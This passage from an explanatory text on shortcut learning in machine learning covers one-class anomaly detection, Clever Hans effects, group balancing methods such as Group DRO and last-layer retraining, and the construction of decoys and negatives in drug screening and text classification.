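Another option is to make an assumption about which positives get labelled. Bekker and colleagues describe a method which assumes that a positive is less likely to be labelled the more it resembles a negative. This fits curators who pick obvious cases, but not curators who prefer a certain camera or hospital regardless of how obvious the case is. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* criticises existing assumptions of this kind as too strong and proposes a more general one. A team has to justify whichever assumption it chooses using what it knows about the curators.

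### Learning from positives alone

One-class learning uses positives alone, without unlabelled data. The classifier learns what positives look like and rejects anything too different from them. Most of this research is on anomaly detection, where the positives are the normal examples.

Ruff and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018, called Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). A network G turns each input into a point, and training pulls the points for the positives towards a chosen centre a. As *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) sets it out, the loss is

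(1/N) Σ ‖G(x_i) − a‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖²

where N is the number of training examples, W stands for the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. A new example counts as positive if its point lies close enough to a.

This loss has a trivial solution. If all the weights are zero, the network maps every input to the same point. If that is the point a, the loss is at its minimum of zero and the classifier accepts everything. Researchers call this hypersphere collapse. Deep SVDD avoids it by restricting the network's design, for instance by leaving out constant terms, which would let the network output the point a for every input.

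*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes ways to remove these restrictions. One penalises the network when its outputs within a training batch become too similar. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first weakness of the original method.

A network can avoid total collapse and still fail to learn the target concept. The loss rewards it for ignoring whatever varies among the positives, and nothing penalises it for also ignoring what separates positives from everything else. For example, a network trained only on photographs of one dog, all taken with the same phone, could learn to place any picture from that phone near the centre. The camera can't be correlated with the label because there are no negatives, but all the positives still share it.

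A semi-supervised version of Deep SVDD also trains on a few labelled anomalies, adding a penalty that grows as a known anomaly gets closer to the centre. This should discourage collapse because the network has to preserve some differences between inputs to keep the penalty low. However, *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* reports that this version also collapses without the design restrictions. The known anomalies are also a small negative set, so they can introduce negative set bias.

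Outlier exposure uses a large collection of unrelated examples as stand-ins for anomalies. This provides much more variety, but these negatives come from a different source than the positives, so the classifier may learn to tell the sources apart rather than the classes (source confounding).

### Right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures from the people around him. Steinmann and colleagues treat "Clever Hans" behaviour in machine learning as another name for relying on a shortcut. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for this behaviour in three kinds of anomaly detector. The first compares an image's pixels with those of the normal training images. The second, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs an image, then measures how much the reconstruction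 differs from the original. The third is a deep one-class model built on features from a pretrained network.

They tested the detectors on corrupted handwritten digits and on MVTec, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material in which people have marked the pixels of each defect. They made an attribution map of each anomaly score and measured its overlap with the marked defect using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Their "Clever Hans score" is the AUC minus this similarity. The table lists some of the highest scores on MVTec and the similarity they imply.

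| Detector | Product | AUC | Match with the defect | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Pixel comparison | Wood | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

In one image, a bottle had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's score came mostly from fine details around the edge. For a zipper that had come open, the deep model's score depended mainly on the border between the fabric and the white background.

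Kauffmann and colleagues trace these errors to the design of the detectors, not to correlations in the data. With so many pixels, all distances between images become similar, so the pixel comparison measures little more than the distance from the average normal image. Ordinary wood grain differs from that average, so it adds to the score. An autoencoder may reconstruct a big smooth stain more easily than harmless fine detail. Pretrained features may discard the part of an image in which a defect appears. If this is right, training on more photographs of undamaged products won't solve the problem.

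The Clever Hans score is a rough measure, though. It subtracts one quantity from a quite different one, so a detector that relied only on the defect could still get a high score if the attribution map were blurry. Kauffmann and colleagues found that averaging the three detectors' anomaly scores gave a lower Clever Hans score than the deep model's, but the average also had a lower AUC, which automatically lowers the Clever Hans score.

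### When the image software changes

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues built a simple detector called D2Neighbors that scores each image by its distance to the most similar normal images. They kept the five MVTec categories where its F1 was above 0.9. Attribution maps showed that the detector relied largely on the defects, but also on very fine background detail.

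They then changed only the software that shrinks the photographs before detection. The new software smooths the image slightly, which most people would call an improvement. The table gives the average F1 with the old and new software. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that compares features of small image regions.

| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
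| D2Neighbors with a blur step | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with a blur step | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had removed fine detail that contributed to every image's anomaly score, so many defective products scored below the threshold. Resetting the threshold might have recovered some of them, but a factory would first have to notice the problem. Blurring the images before they reached the detector prevented nearly all of the loss, which is good evidence that fine detail was the cause. The original test set had not revealed the problem because its images had gone through the same software as the training images.

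### Shortcuts inherited from pretrained features

A small classifier built on a pretrained network's features can inherit a shortcut from them. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic by combining two collections of chest X-rays. The older collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contained only negatives. The newer one, hosted on GitHub, had 342 positives and 193 negatives. They trained a classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images.

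The classifier's overall balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub images. Attribution maps showed that PubMedCLIP's features for COVID-positive X-rays were similar because of text printed on the images.

The test included only 25 GitHub negatives, so the 40% is ten images. All the positives also came from GitHub, so source confounding could have produced much of the gap even with perfect features. Kauffmann and colleagues isolated the role of the features better in tests on ordinary photographs. They trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then inserted the same logo into every test image. With CLIP's features, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. With features from SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images without captions, accuracy hardly changed.

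SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness, because both learn by matching altered crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle of the picture is often enough to make the match. When the task was to identify kinds of fish, their features responded to the people holding the fish. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins on a rebalanced test set where every picture included a person.

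The researchers repaired CLIP by removing the channels in an early layer that responded most to text. This raised accuracy on trucks with the logo to 85.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the original images. The repair changed the shared features rather than a single classifier. But the researchers first had to discover that text was the problem, and the same repair would harm any classifier that needs to recognise text.

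## Does balancing the labels remove the shortcut?

A team with at least some genuine negatives can leave its examples unchanged and adjust how much each one counts. With 900 positives and 100 negatives, the usual advice is to balance the labels by either dropping 800 positives or giving each negative nine times the weight of a positive. A classifier can then no longer get a low loss by always answering "positive". But it can still use any cue that is more common under one label than the other, because balancing the labels doesn't remove that difference.

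### Four groups of boats

The table covers two invented collections, each with 900 photographs of boats and 100 without. In the first, every boat is on water and every photograph without a boat shows dry land. In the second, 2% of the photographs under each label are exceptions. The last column gives the training-set accuracy of a rule that answers "boat" whenever it detects water.

| Training set | Boat, water | Boat, land | No boat, water | No boat, land | Water rule |
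|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions, as collected | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| No exceptions, labels balanced | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 2% exceptions, as collected | 882 | 18 | 2 | 98 | 98% |
| 2% exceptions, labels balanced | 98 | 2 | 2 | 98 | 98% |
| 2% exceptions, groups balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Dropping boats at random makes the label totals equal, but the water rule stays exactly as accurate as before because only the label balance changes in the formula for the log odds. Equal class weights failed against the missing marker for the same reason.

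Balancing the groups breaks the link, because water is then as common in photographs without boats as in those with them. The four groups don't have to be the same size. A set with 90 boats on water, 10 boats on land, 9 photographs of empty water and 1 of empty land would also make water uninformative. However, balancing may leave little data. In the table, the team has to throw away 992 of its 1,000 photographs.

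Balancing the labels can give a cue more influence over the classifier's answers. A common task built on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is to classify whether a person is blond. The training set has 24,267 blond people, of whom 1,387 are men, and 138,503 people who aren't blond, of whom 66,874 are men (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*). So 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Because both shares are below half, a classifier that detected only a person's sex would label everyone "not blond". Label balancing raises the shares to about 65% and 11%, so the same classifier would label every woman "blond", even though the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men both before and after balancing.

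### Why a large network can ignore the weights

Instead of discarding photographs, a team can keep them all and weight each one by how rare its group is. The training loss becomes

(1/n) Σ loss(example i) / p(group of example i)

where n is the number of examples and p is the group's share of the training set. In the boat collection with exceptions, each photograph of empty water gets a weight of 500 and each boat on water gets a weight of about 1.1. All four groups then contribute equally to the loss, which seems to give the benefit of a balanced set without the waste.

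Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this stops working in large networks. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA with these weights. The smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74%. Networks large enough to classify every training image correctly had better average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. When they instead cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images, a large network reached a worst-group accuracy of 85%.

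The weights lose their effect because they multiply the loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly and confidently, the loss on each is close to zero, and multiplying it by a moderate weight keeps it close to zero. When a flat boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression trained without a penalty on large coefficients reaches the same boundary whatever weights the groups have. This is the boundary with the largest margin, or distance to the nearest training example.

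This doesn't yet explain why the boundary should follow the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model that has a core feature, a spurious feature and a very large number of irrelevant random features. The model can use the random features to memorise individual examples, but memorising makes its weights larger, and the largest-margin boundary is the one that fits every example with the smallest weights. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions. If the core feature is noisy, a model that relies on it has to memorise some fixed share of all the examples. The squared size of the weights is therefore

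- with the spurious feature, at most a + b × (number of exceptions)
- with the core feature, at least c × (number of examples)

where a, b and c are constants. When exceptions are rare, the shortcut needs less memorising. Discarding examples from the large groups lowers the second quantity and leaves the first alone, which is why it can succeed where weighting fails.

They proved that a large enough model gets at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong in an extreme case, where at most one example in 2,001 is an exception. Large models also did worse in a simulation in which 10% of the 3,000 examples were exceptions. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, compared with about 45% for the largest models. Larger models did not do worse when the groups were balanced, or when the spurious feature was noisy enough compared with the core one.

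### Robust optimisation and simple balancing

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, changes the weights during training. Its objective is to find the network that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

At each step, the algorithm measures the loss on every group, raises the weights of the groups with high losses, and updates the network using the weighted sum of the losses. A network can also meet this objective by memorising the rare examples, so the method needs strong weight decay or early stopping. The algorithm can also add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the builders choose. With C = 1, a group of 8 examples gets an extra 0.35 and a group of 392 gets 0.05, so training focuses more on small groups, where the network is likely to generalise poorly.

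Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested whether this was better than plain balancing. They balanced labels or groups either by drawing rare examples more often or by discarding common ones before training. Their datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which negative words tend to accompany contradictions, as in SNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

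| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Labels balanced by sampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Labels balanced by discarding | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Groups balanced by sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

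Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Elsewhere, balancing the groups did about as well and was simpler.

MultiNLI is also a useful check on label balancing because its three labels are already almost equally common. With ordinary training, the model still misclassified about a third of the worst group. Discarding pairs to balance the labels removed only about 300 of 206,000, yet the score was 2.7 points lower than with ordinary training, so differences of that size in the table probably mean little.

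The drop on CivilComments is too large to dismiss in this way. Worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points when the researchers equalised the labels by discarding 208,000 of the 239,000 non-toxic comments, but rose by 6 when they balanced the labels by sampling. So label balancing can help or hurt, depending on how it is done. When it helps, it is probably because the worst group belongs to the rarer label. Blond men are one such group, so giving more weight to all blond people also gives more weight to them.

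Every figure in the table also depends on knowing the groups. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point, including those for ordinary training, by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the methods lost 10 to 24 points, averaged over the four datasets. Average accuracy is a poor guide because the shortcut may improve it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression problem that relying on a spurious correlation can improve results on data like the training set.

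### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the target concept. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on images of the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

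| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had trained on no exceptions, and it misclassified most of its worst group on ordinary images. Without a misleading background, it recognised the birds about as well as the other networks did.

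This suggests a repair that retrains only the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer. The builders train the network as usual and freeze the earlier layers. They then collect a small set with equal numbers of images from each group, preferably images the network hasn't trained on, and fit a new last layer to it by logistic regression. The new layer can give less weight to the background and more to the bird, as long as the earlier layers represent both.

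The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they had probably learned useful features for birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as an easy spurious cue. The bottom half was the core feature, which was one of a different pair of digits, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the cue matched the label in every training image, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A new linear classifier, fitted to the frozen features using balanced examples, could still recover the digits and clothes accurately, but it did much worse on the cars and trucks. When the cue didn't match the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new classifier recovered all three.

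Despite gradient starvation, a network therefore often, but not always, learns enough of the target concept for a new last layer to use. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group, but that the retrained network is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

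### When there are only a few exceptions

These methods did well on datasets that contained enough exceptions to learn from. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared newer methods with last-layer retraining and Group DRO when exceptions were very scarce. For four image tasks, they built training sets of 800 images and validation sets of 200, with equal numbers of each label. In one version of each, the four combinations of label and cue made up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images, so the cue still predicted the label 98% of the time even though the labels were balanced.

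A fifth task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, used real data in which maturity is naturally linked to size. Its smallest group had 93 training images, compared with 8 in the other tasks.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when the methods had correct group labels. RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to the cue. CFKD adds copies of the training images in which the cue is changed but the target concept isn't.

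| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair; sex | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Tumour; hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Follicle maturity; size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

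The first column shows that even with exactly balanced labels, ordinary training produced networks that misclassified nearly every example in their worst group on three of the tasks.

Last-layer retraining was weak on the first four tasks, but the test put it at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender took its balanced set from the original training images, which provided only 32 images. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no loss to learn from. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network still misclassified 18% of them, the method had the highest figure of all. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers applied it to a network that had already learned the shortcut instead of using it from the start.

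CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation, checked the altered images in place of a human expert. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The method isn't reliably best, either. In another version of the tumour task, where only one group was rare, it reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

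Nearly everyone had trouble with the validation sets because they contained only two images from each rare group. Measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right about 60% of these images has a 36% chance of scoring 100%. The more settings a team tries, the more likely it is to pick one that was merely lucky. Delzer and Bender found that selecting settings by validation score sometimes gave the wrong ones, especially for methods with many settings to tune.

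### Changing the patients' ages but not the number who are ill

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) separates the two kinds of balance differently, by keeping the proportion of sick patients the same and changing only the age gap between sick and healthy patients. The researchers trained networks to find effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Patients with effusion were 51.3 years old on average and patients without it were 48.2. The researchers made a biased training set by leaving out mostly older healthy patients and younger sick ones, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. They made a balanced set by matching the ages. They did not alter the X-rays themselves.

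It is harder to tell whether age is a shortcut than whether a watermark is, because age affects the risk of many diseases and so may be legitimate evidence. Brown and colleagues therefore counted age as a shortcut only if using it made the network's errors more unequal between ages without considerably improving its overall performance.

To test this, the researchers gave each network a second output that predicted the patient's age. By changing the strength and direction of the training signal from this output, they could make the network represent age more or less clearly. They trained 125 networks on each dataset, using 25 signal strengths and five random starting points. For each network, they measured how accurately a linear model could predict age from the last layer before the output, and how much the hit rate and false-alarm rate changed with age. If these rates varied more with age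 in networks that represented age more clearly, they took that as a sign of a shortcut.

| Training set | AUC for effusion | Correlation between age information and unequal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3-year gap | 0.882 | 0.22 |
| Biased, 11-year gap | 0.901 | 0.67 |
| Balanced, ages matched | 0.883 | −0.12, not significant |

The shortcut became much stronger with the wider age gap, and the test no longer detected it once the ages matched. The label balance could not explain these changes. A team that looked only at AUC would have preferred the biased set, because age was a better predictor there.

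Among networks that represented age about equally well, error rates changed by an average of 47% per decade of life in those trained on the biased set and 1.6% in those trained on the balanced set. So balancing could reduce the networks' reliance on age without removing age from their representations, because age no longer helped predict the label. It did not lower AUC.

The test can detect a dependence on age but doesn't measure how much harm the dependence does. It can also miss the dependence if the researchers can't vary the age information enough, or if some ages have too few patients. In a separate test on skin photographs, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the network's errors varied a great deal with age. But the correlation was weak and not significant (p = 0.07). A large age gap between the classes is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut,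 but it doesn't prove there is one.

### Why more negatives can raise precision without removing the shortcut

Studies that change the number of negatives often report precision and recall (the share of positives that a classifier finds). In *The influence of negative training set size on machine learning-based virtual screening* (2014), Kurczab, Smusz and Bojarski found that adding negatives while keeping the positives fixed generally raised precision and somewhat lowered recall.

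You'd expect precision to rise and recall to fall if the classifiers simply became more reluctant to answer "positive". Adding negatives of the same kind changes only the label balance, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold. Suppose a classifier accepts 90 of 100 positives and 90 of 900 negatives, which gives 90% recall and 50% precision. With a stricter threshold, it might accept 80 positives and 40 negatives, which gives 80% recall and 67% precision, but it would still rank every molecule in the same order and use the same cues.

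The added negatives could also have weakened a shortcut if they included molecules that shared cues with the positives. Precision and recall can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would compare the classifiers at the same recall and then measure their accuracy on negatives that have the suspected cue and on positives that lack it.

### Unknown cues and empty groups

Balancing groups requires a team to know what the cue is and which examples have it. Just Train Twice, a method that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also tested, is meant to avoid this. It trains a network briefly, adds many copies of the examples the network misclassified to the training set, and trains again, on the assumption that those examples are mostly exceptions to a shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for balancing the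 labels by sampling. Even these results relied on group labels in the validation set. If a team can label the groups in only part of its data, the validation set is probably the best place to start.

Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering the network's attribution maps. They got no usable labels for four of their nine datasets and had to mark the clusters by hand for the others. In the smiling task, the method assigned 30 images to one rare group, but only six belonged there. Group DRO nevertheless had a higher worst-group accuracy with these faulty labels (40.8%) than with the correct ones (4.8%). Chance is a likely explanation, given the two-image validation groups.

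If a group has no training examples, even perfect labels don't help. Two classifiers can agree on every training photograph but disagree about boats on land, which the training set doesn't contain. Their weighted losses are then identical whatever the weights, so reweighting can't favour the better one. Group DRO has no loss to measure for the empty group, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves no data.

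A team has more options if only one group is empty. Suppose it has no photographs of boats on land but has photographs of water without boats and of land without boats. It can use those to find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates water from land, and remove that direction or penalise the network for using it. This works only if the network represents water in much the same way with a boat as without one, and if removing the direction doesn't also remove evidence of boats.

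When every positive comes from one source and every negative from another, two groups are empty, so this comparison is impossible within either label. Last-layer retraining could still work if the network has learned the target concept, as the network trained on Waterbirds without exceptions had, but the team has to collect or make some examples from the missing groups to fit the new layer.

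## Which changes to the examples remove the shortcut?

New examples weaken a shortcut only if they change how common the cue is under each label. In the invented date-stamp collection, the stamp appeared on 60% of the 900 positives and 5% of the 100 negatives. Adding 138 stamped negatives would raise the stamped share of negatives to 60%, so the stamp would no longer help a classifier predict the label. Adding 500 would raise it to 84%, making the stamp weak evidence for the negative label. If all the new negatives came from one website, the classifier could learn to recognise the website instead.

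### Decoys made to order

DUD-E's decoys let networks pick out active molecules without any information about the protein. The decoys came from a fixed database, which often contains no close match for a given active molecule. In *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning*, Imrie, Bradley and Deane (2021) instead used a program called DeepCoy, which takes an active molecule and generates new ones with similar physical properties but a different structure.

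DeepCoy is a neural network that works on atoms and the bonds between them. It learned to make decoys by training on pairs of molecules, turning one molecule in each pair into the other. The two had the same number of each common kind of atom and similar properties, but little structural similarity. To make a decoy, the network takes an active and some random noise and builds a new molecule bond by bond. Imrie and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each active, then kept those that matched its properties well without looking too much like any known active.

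This largely removed the targeted cue. Imrie and colleagues measured how well DUD-E's six matching properties separate actives from decoys, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 0.5 (completely). The average score fell from 0.166 to 0.032. But a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) could still partly separate them using only those six properties, with a median AUC of 0.67, down from 0.81 with the original decoys.

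Part of the remaining signal comes from the positives. All 63 actives for the protein SAHH contain a similar fused-ring system, and better decoys can't make the actives more varied. SAHH's separation score on a longer list of 27 properties fell only from 0.34 to 0.29.

DeepCoy also leaves a cue in the structures. It makes decoys unlike the actives so that few will bind. Their average similarity to the closest active was about the same as for the original decoys (0.26 compared with 0.25), so a network could still find actives by their resemblance to known ones. A random forest that receives only physical properties can't detect that resemblance, so a ligand-only network like Chen and colleagues' would be a better test.

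The generator can also leave its own traces. DeepCoy's decoys for a second dataset, DEKOIS 2.0, were harder to synthesise than the actives. They averaged 3.55 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 10, compared with 3.13 for the actives and 3.21 for the original decoys, so they matched the actives less closely than the originals did. For DUD-E, Imrie and colleagues added ease of synthesis to the properties to match, and the generated decoys came closer to the actives than the originals had. This only works for traces that somebody has thought of, and Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that their decoys may contain biases they don't know about.

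They also found that an outside test set can share the training set's shortcut. Random forests trained on six properties of DUD-E's original molecules had an average AUC of 0.70 on a separate collection from ChEMBL, a database of molecules and their biological activity. With more properties, the AUC was 0.84, probably because the decoys in both collections came from the same database. When the forests were trained on DeepCoy's decoys instead, these figures fell to 0.54 and 0.57. A team that trained on DUD-E and checked its model on the ChEMBL collection could have mistaken the shortcut for generalisation.

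### Balancing every drug and protein

In datasets of drug–protein pairs, the cue can be how much researchers have studied the protein. *Drug Target Identification with Machine Learning* (Najm, Azencott and colleagues, 2021) used 14,637 known pairs from the DrugBank database, covering 2,670 proteins. About 5% of the proteins account for 44% of the pairs, because research has concentrated on a few diseases.

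Suppose a team pairs drugs and proteins at random to add as many negatives as there are positives. Each protein then appears in about 5.5 negatives on average. One protein involved in inflammation has 109 known drugs, so it would appear in about 20 times as many positives as negatives. A classifier could do well on that protein's pairs by predicting "binds" regardless of the drug.

Najm and colleagues removed this cue by making each protein and drug appear in as many negative pairs as positive ones. Every protein and drug has a counter that starts at its number of known partners. The program begins with the most studied proteins and picks a random drug that isn't known to bind the protein and whose counter is still above zero. It labels the pair negative, lowers both counters by one, and repeats until all the counters reach zero.

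The table gives the share of negatives that the classifier accepted, by how many molecules were already known to bind to the protein.

| Known ligands | Random negatives | Balanced negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| 11 to 20 | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| 21 to 30 | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| More than 30 | 18.6% | 9.0% |

False positives roughly halved for the most studied proteins and rose slightly for some less studied ones. However, each column comes from cross-validation on its own dataset, so both the training and test negatives differ between columns.

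In a second, fairer test, Najm and colleagues took 200 approved drugs with at most four known targets, hid one target of each, and had the classifier rank all 2,670 proteins. They counted a protein as a candidate if it scored above 0.7 and ranked in the top 27. With balanced negatives, the number of false candidates fell for 106 drugs, rose for 9 and stayed the same for 85, but the number of hidden targets among the candidates only rose from 103 to 104. The main benefit is therefore fewer experiments wasted on false candidates.

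Even that benefit is a little uncertain, because some of the "false" candidates may be real targets that nobody has tested. A protein may also have many known ligands partly because it binds many kinds of molecule. Balancing removes that legitimate evidence along with the effect of research attention.

### Hard negatives that may be positives

Negatives that closely resemble positives are harder to reject with a crude rule, but they are also more likely to be hidden positives. Suppose 1% of random molecules bind to a certain protein, but 20% of molecules very similar to a known binder do. Then 500 random negatives would include about 5 hidden positives, and 500 similar ones would include about 100. Those 100 are also close to the boundary the classifier needs to learn, so they would teach it to reject molecules it should accept.

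One compromise is to use negatives of intermediate difficulty. In *Prodrug-ML*, Ugurlu and He (2026) tried this with prodrugs, inactive compounds that the body turns into active drugs. They had 610 known prodrugs but no confirmed negatives, so they took decoys from three sources: DUD-E's procedure, random ChEMBL molecules, and ChEMBL molecules that passed a set of chemical filters.

Ugurlu and He discarded training decoys whose similarity to the closest prodrug was above 0.90, because they might be hidden positives, or below 0.30, because they were too easy. They also trained a classifier to identify each decoy's source and discarded those whose source was easy to recognise. Finally, they looked for small sets of structural features that revealed little about the source.

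With all 2,048 features, a classifier could identify a decoy's source 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With either of two selected feature sets, it was right 37% to 39% of the time. The prodrug classifier had an AUC of 0.947 with all the features. The final model, which combines classifiers trained on the selected sets, had an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.87. Ugurlu and He attribute the higher AUC to source-specific cues. They may be right, but dropping features also discards real information about prodrugs. The source test compares decoys only with one another, so it doesn't show what separates decoys from prodrugs. Comparing the full and selected feature sets also can't show whether discarding decoys helped, because the filtering stayed the same.

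Using chemical filters to avoid hidden positives can create a new shortcut. Many prodrugs contain groups, such as esters or phosphates, that the body can split off. To keep prodrugs out of the third source, Ugurlu and He removed every molecule with such groups. An ester is therefore stronger evidence of a prodrug in their data than it would be among ordinary molecules. The other two sources should partly offset this, since they had no such filter.

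A mixture of negatives made the microRNA classifier fail, but these three sources of decoys seem more compatible with each other. With one of the selected feature sets, classifiers trained on decoys from a single source had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on other decoys from the same source and 0.78 to 0.81 on decoys from the other two.

### Adding and editing text

Curators can also add examples that combine the cue with the other label. In a detector of toxic comments, where the toxic comments are the positives, words such as "gay" can occur more often in abuse than in the rest of the training set, so the detector may flag a harmless comment by someone who mentions being gay. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues took a collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and added non-toxic passages, drawn from Wikipedia articles, that contained such words. They reported that this reduced the bias without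 making the detector worse overall.

These additions weaken the link between these words and the label, much as negative instructions weakened the link between mentioning an object and answering "yes". But encyclopaedia articles and online comments are written in different styles, so a classifier could learn that the words are harmless in formal prose and still treat them as a sign of abuse in conversation. Harmless comments from the same discussion pages would be a closer match in style.

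Editing an existing example gives an even closer match. To build a contrast set, people who know the task make small changes to test examples, usually ones that change the correct label. For instance, replacing "dull" with "interesting" in "The film was never dull" reverses the sentiment. A classifier that relies on "never" will probably give both versions the same label.

Training on counterfactually edited data uses the same idea. If the training set contains both the original sentence and its edited version, every unedited word appears once under each label, so none of those words can predict the label within the pair. Unlike reweighting, this can work even when a group starts out with no examples.

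The edits can also introduce new cues. If editors usually reverse the label by adding "not", that word becomes a shortcut, as "nobody" did in SNLI. Authorship can also become a cue when most of the original examples are positive. Suppose a team has 900 positives and 100 negatives written by people, and has a language model write negative versions of 800 of the positives. The language model will then have written 89% of the negatives and none of the positives, so a classifier could learn to detect machine-written text. Having the language model also rewrite positives without changing their label would make machine-written text a less reliable sign of a negative.

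### Changing the boxes and not the photographs

Sometimes the cue comes from how people annotated the examples. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, studied a detector trained on 3,288 photographs of grapevines, with boxes drawn around the signs of six diseases. Hardly any of the photographs show only healthy plants, so the detector had almost no examples where it should draw no boxes.

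For five of the diseases, annotators had mostly drawn boxes around individual spots or patches, and the median box for each disease covered between 0.6% and 8% of the image. For mosaic virus, which discolours whole leaves, they had mostly drawn a box around the leaf, and the median box covered 43% of the image. Mosaic virus had the fewest training boxes but the highest average precision.

Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants. It drew 12,221 boxes, all of them false positives because these plants can't have grape diseases. It labelled 66% of the boxes mosaic virus, although that disease accounted for only 5% of the training boxes.

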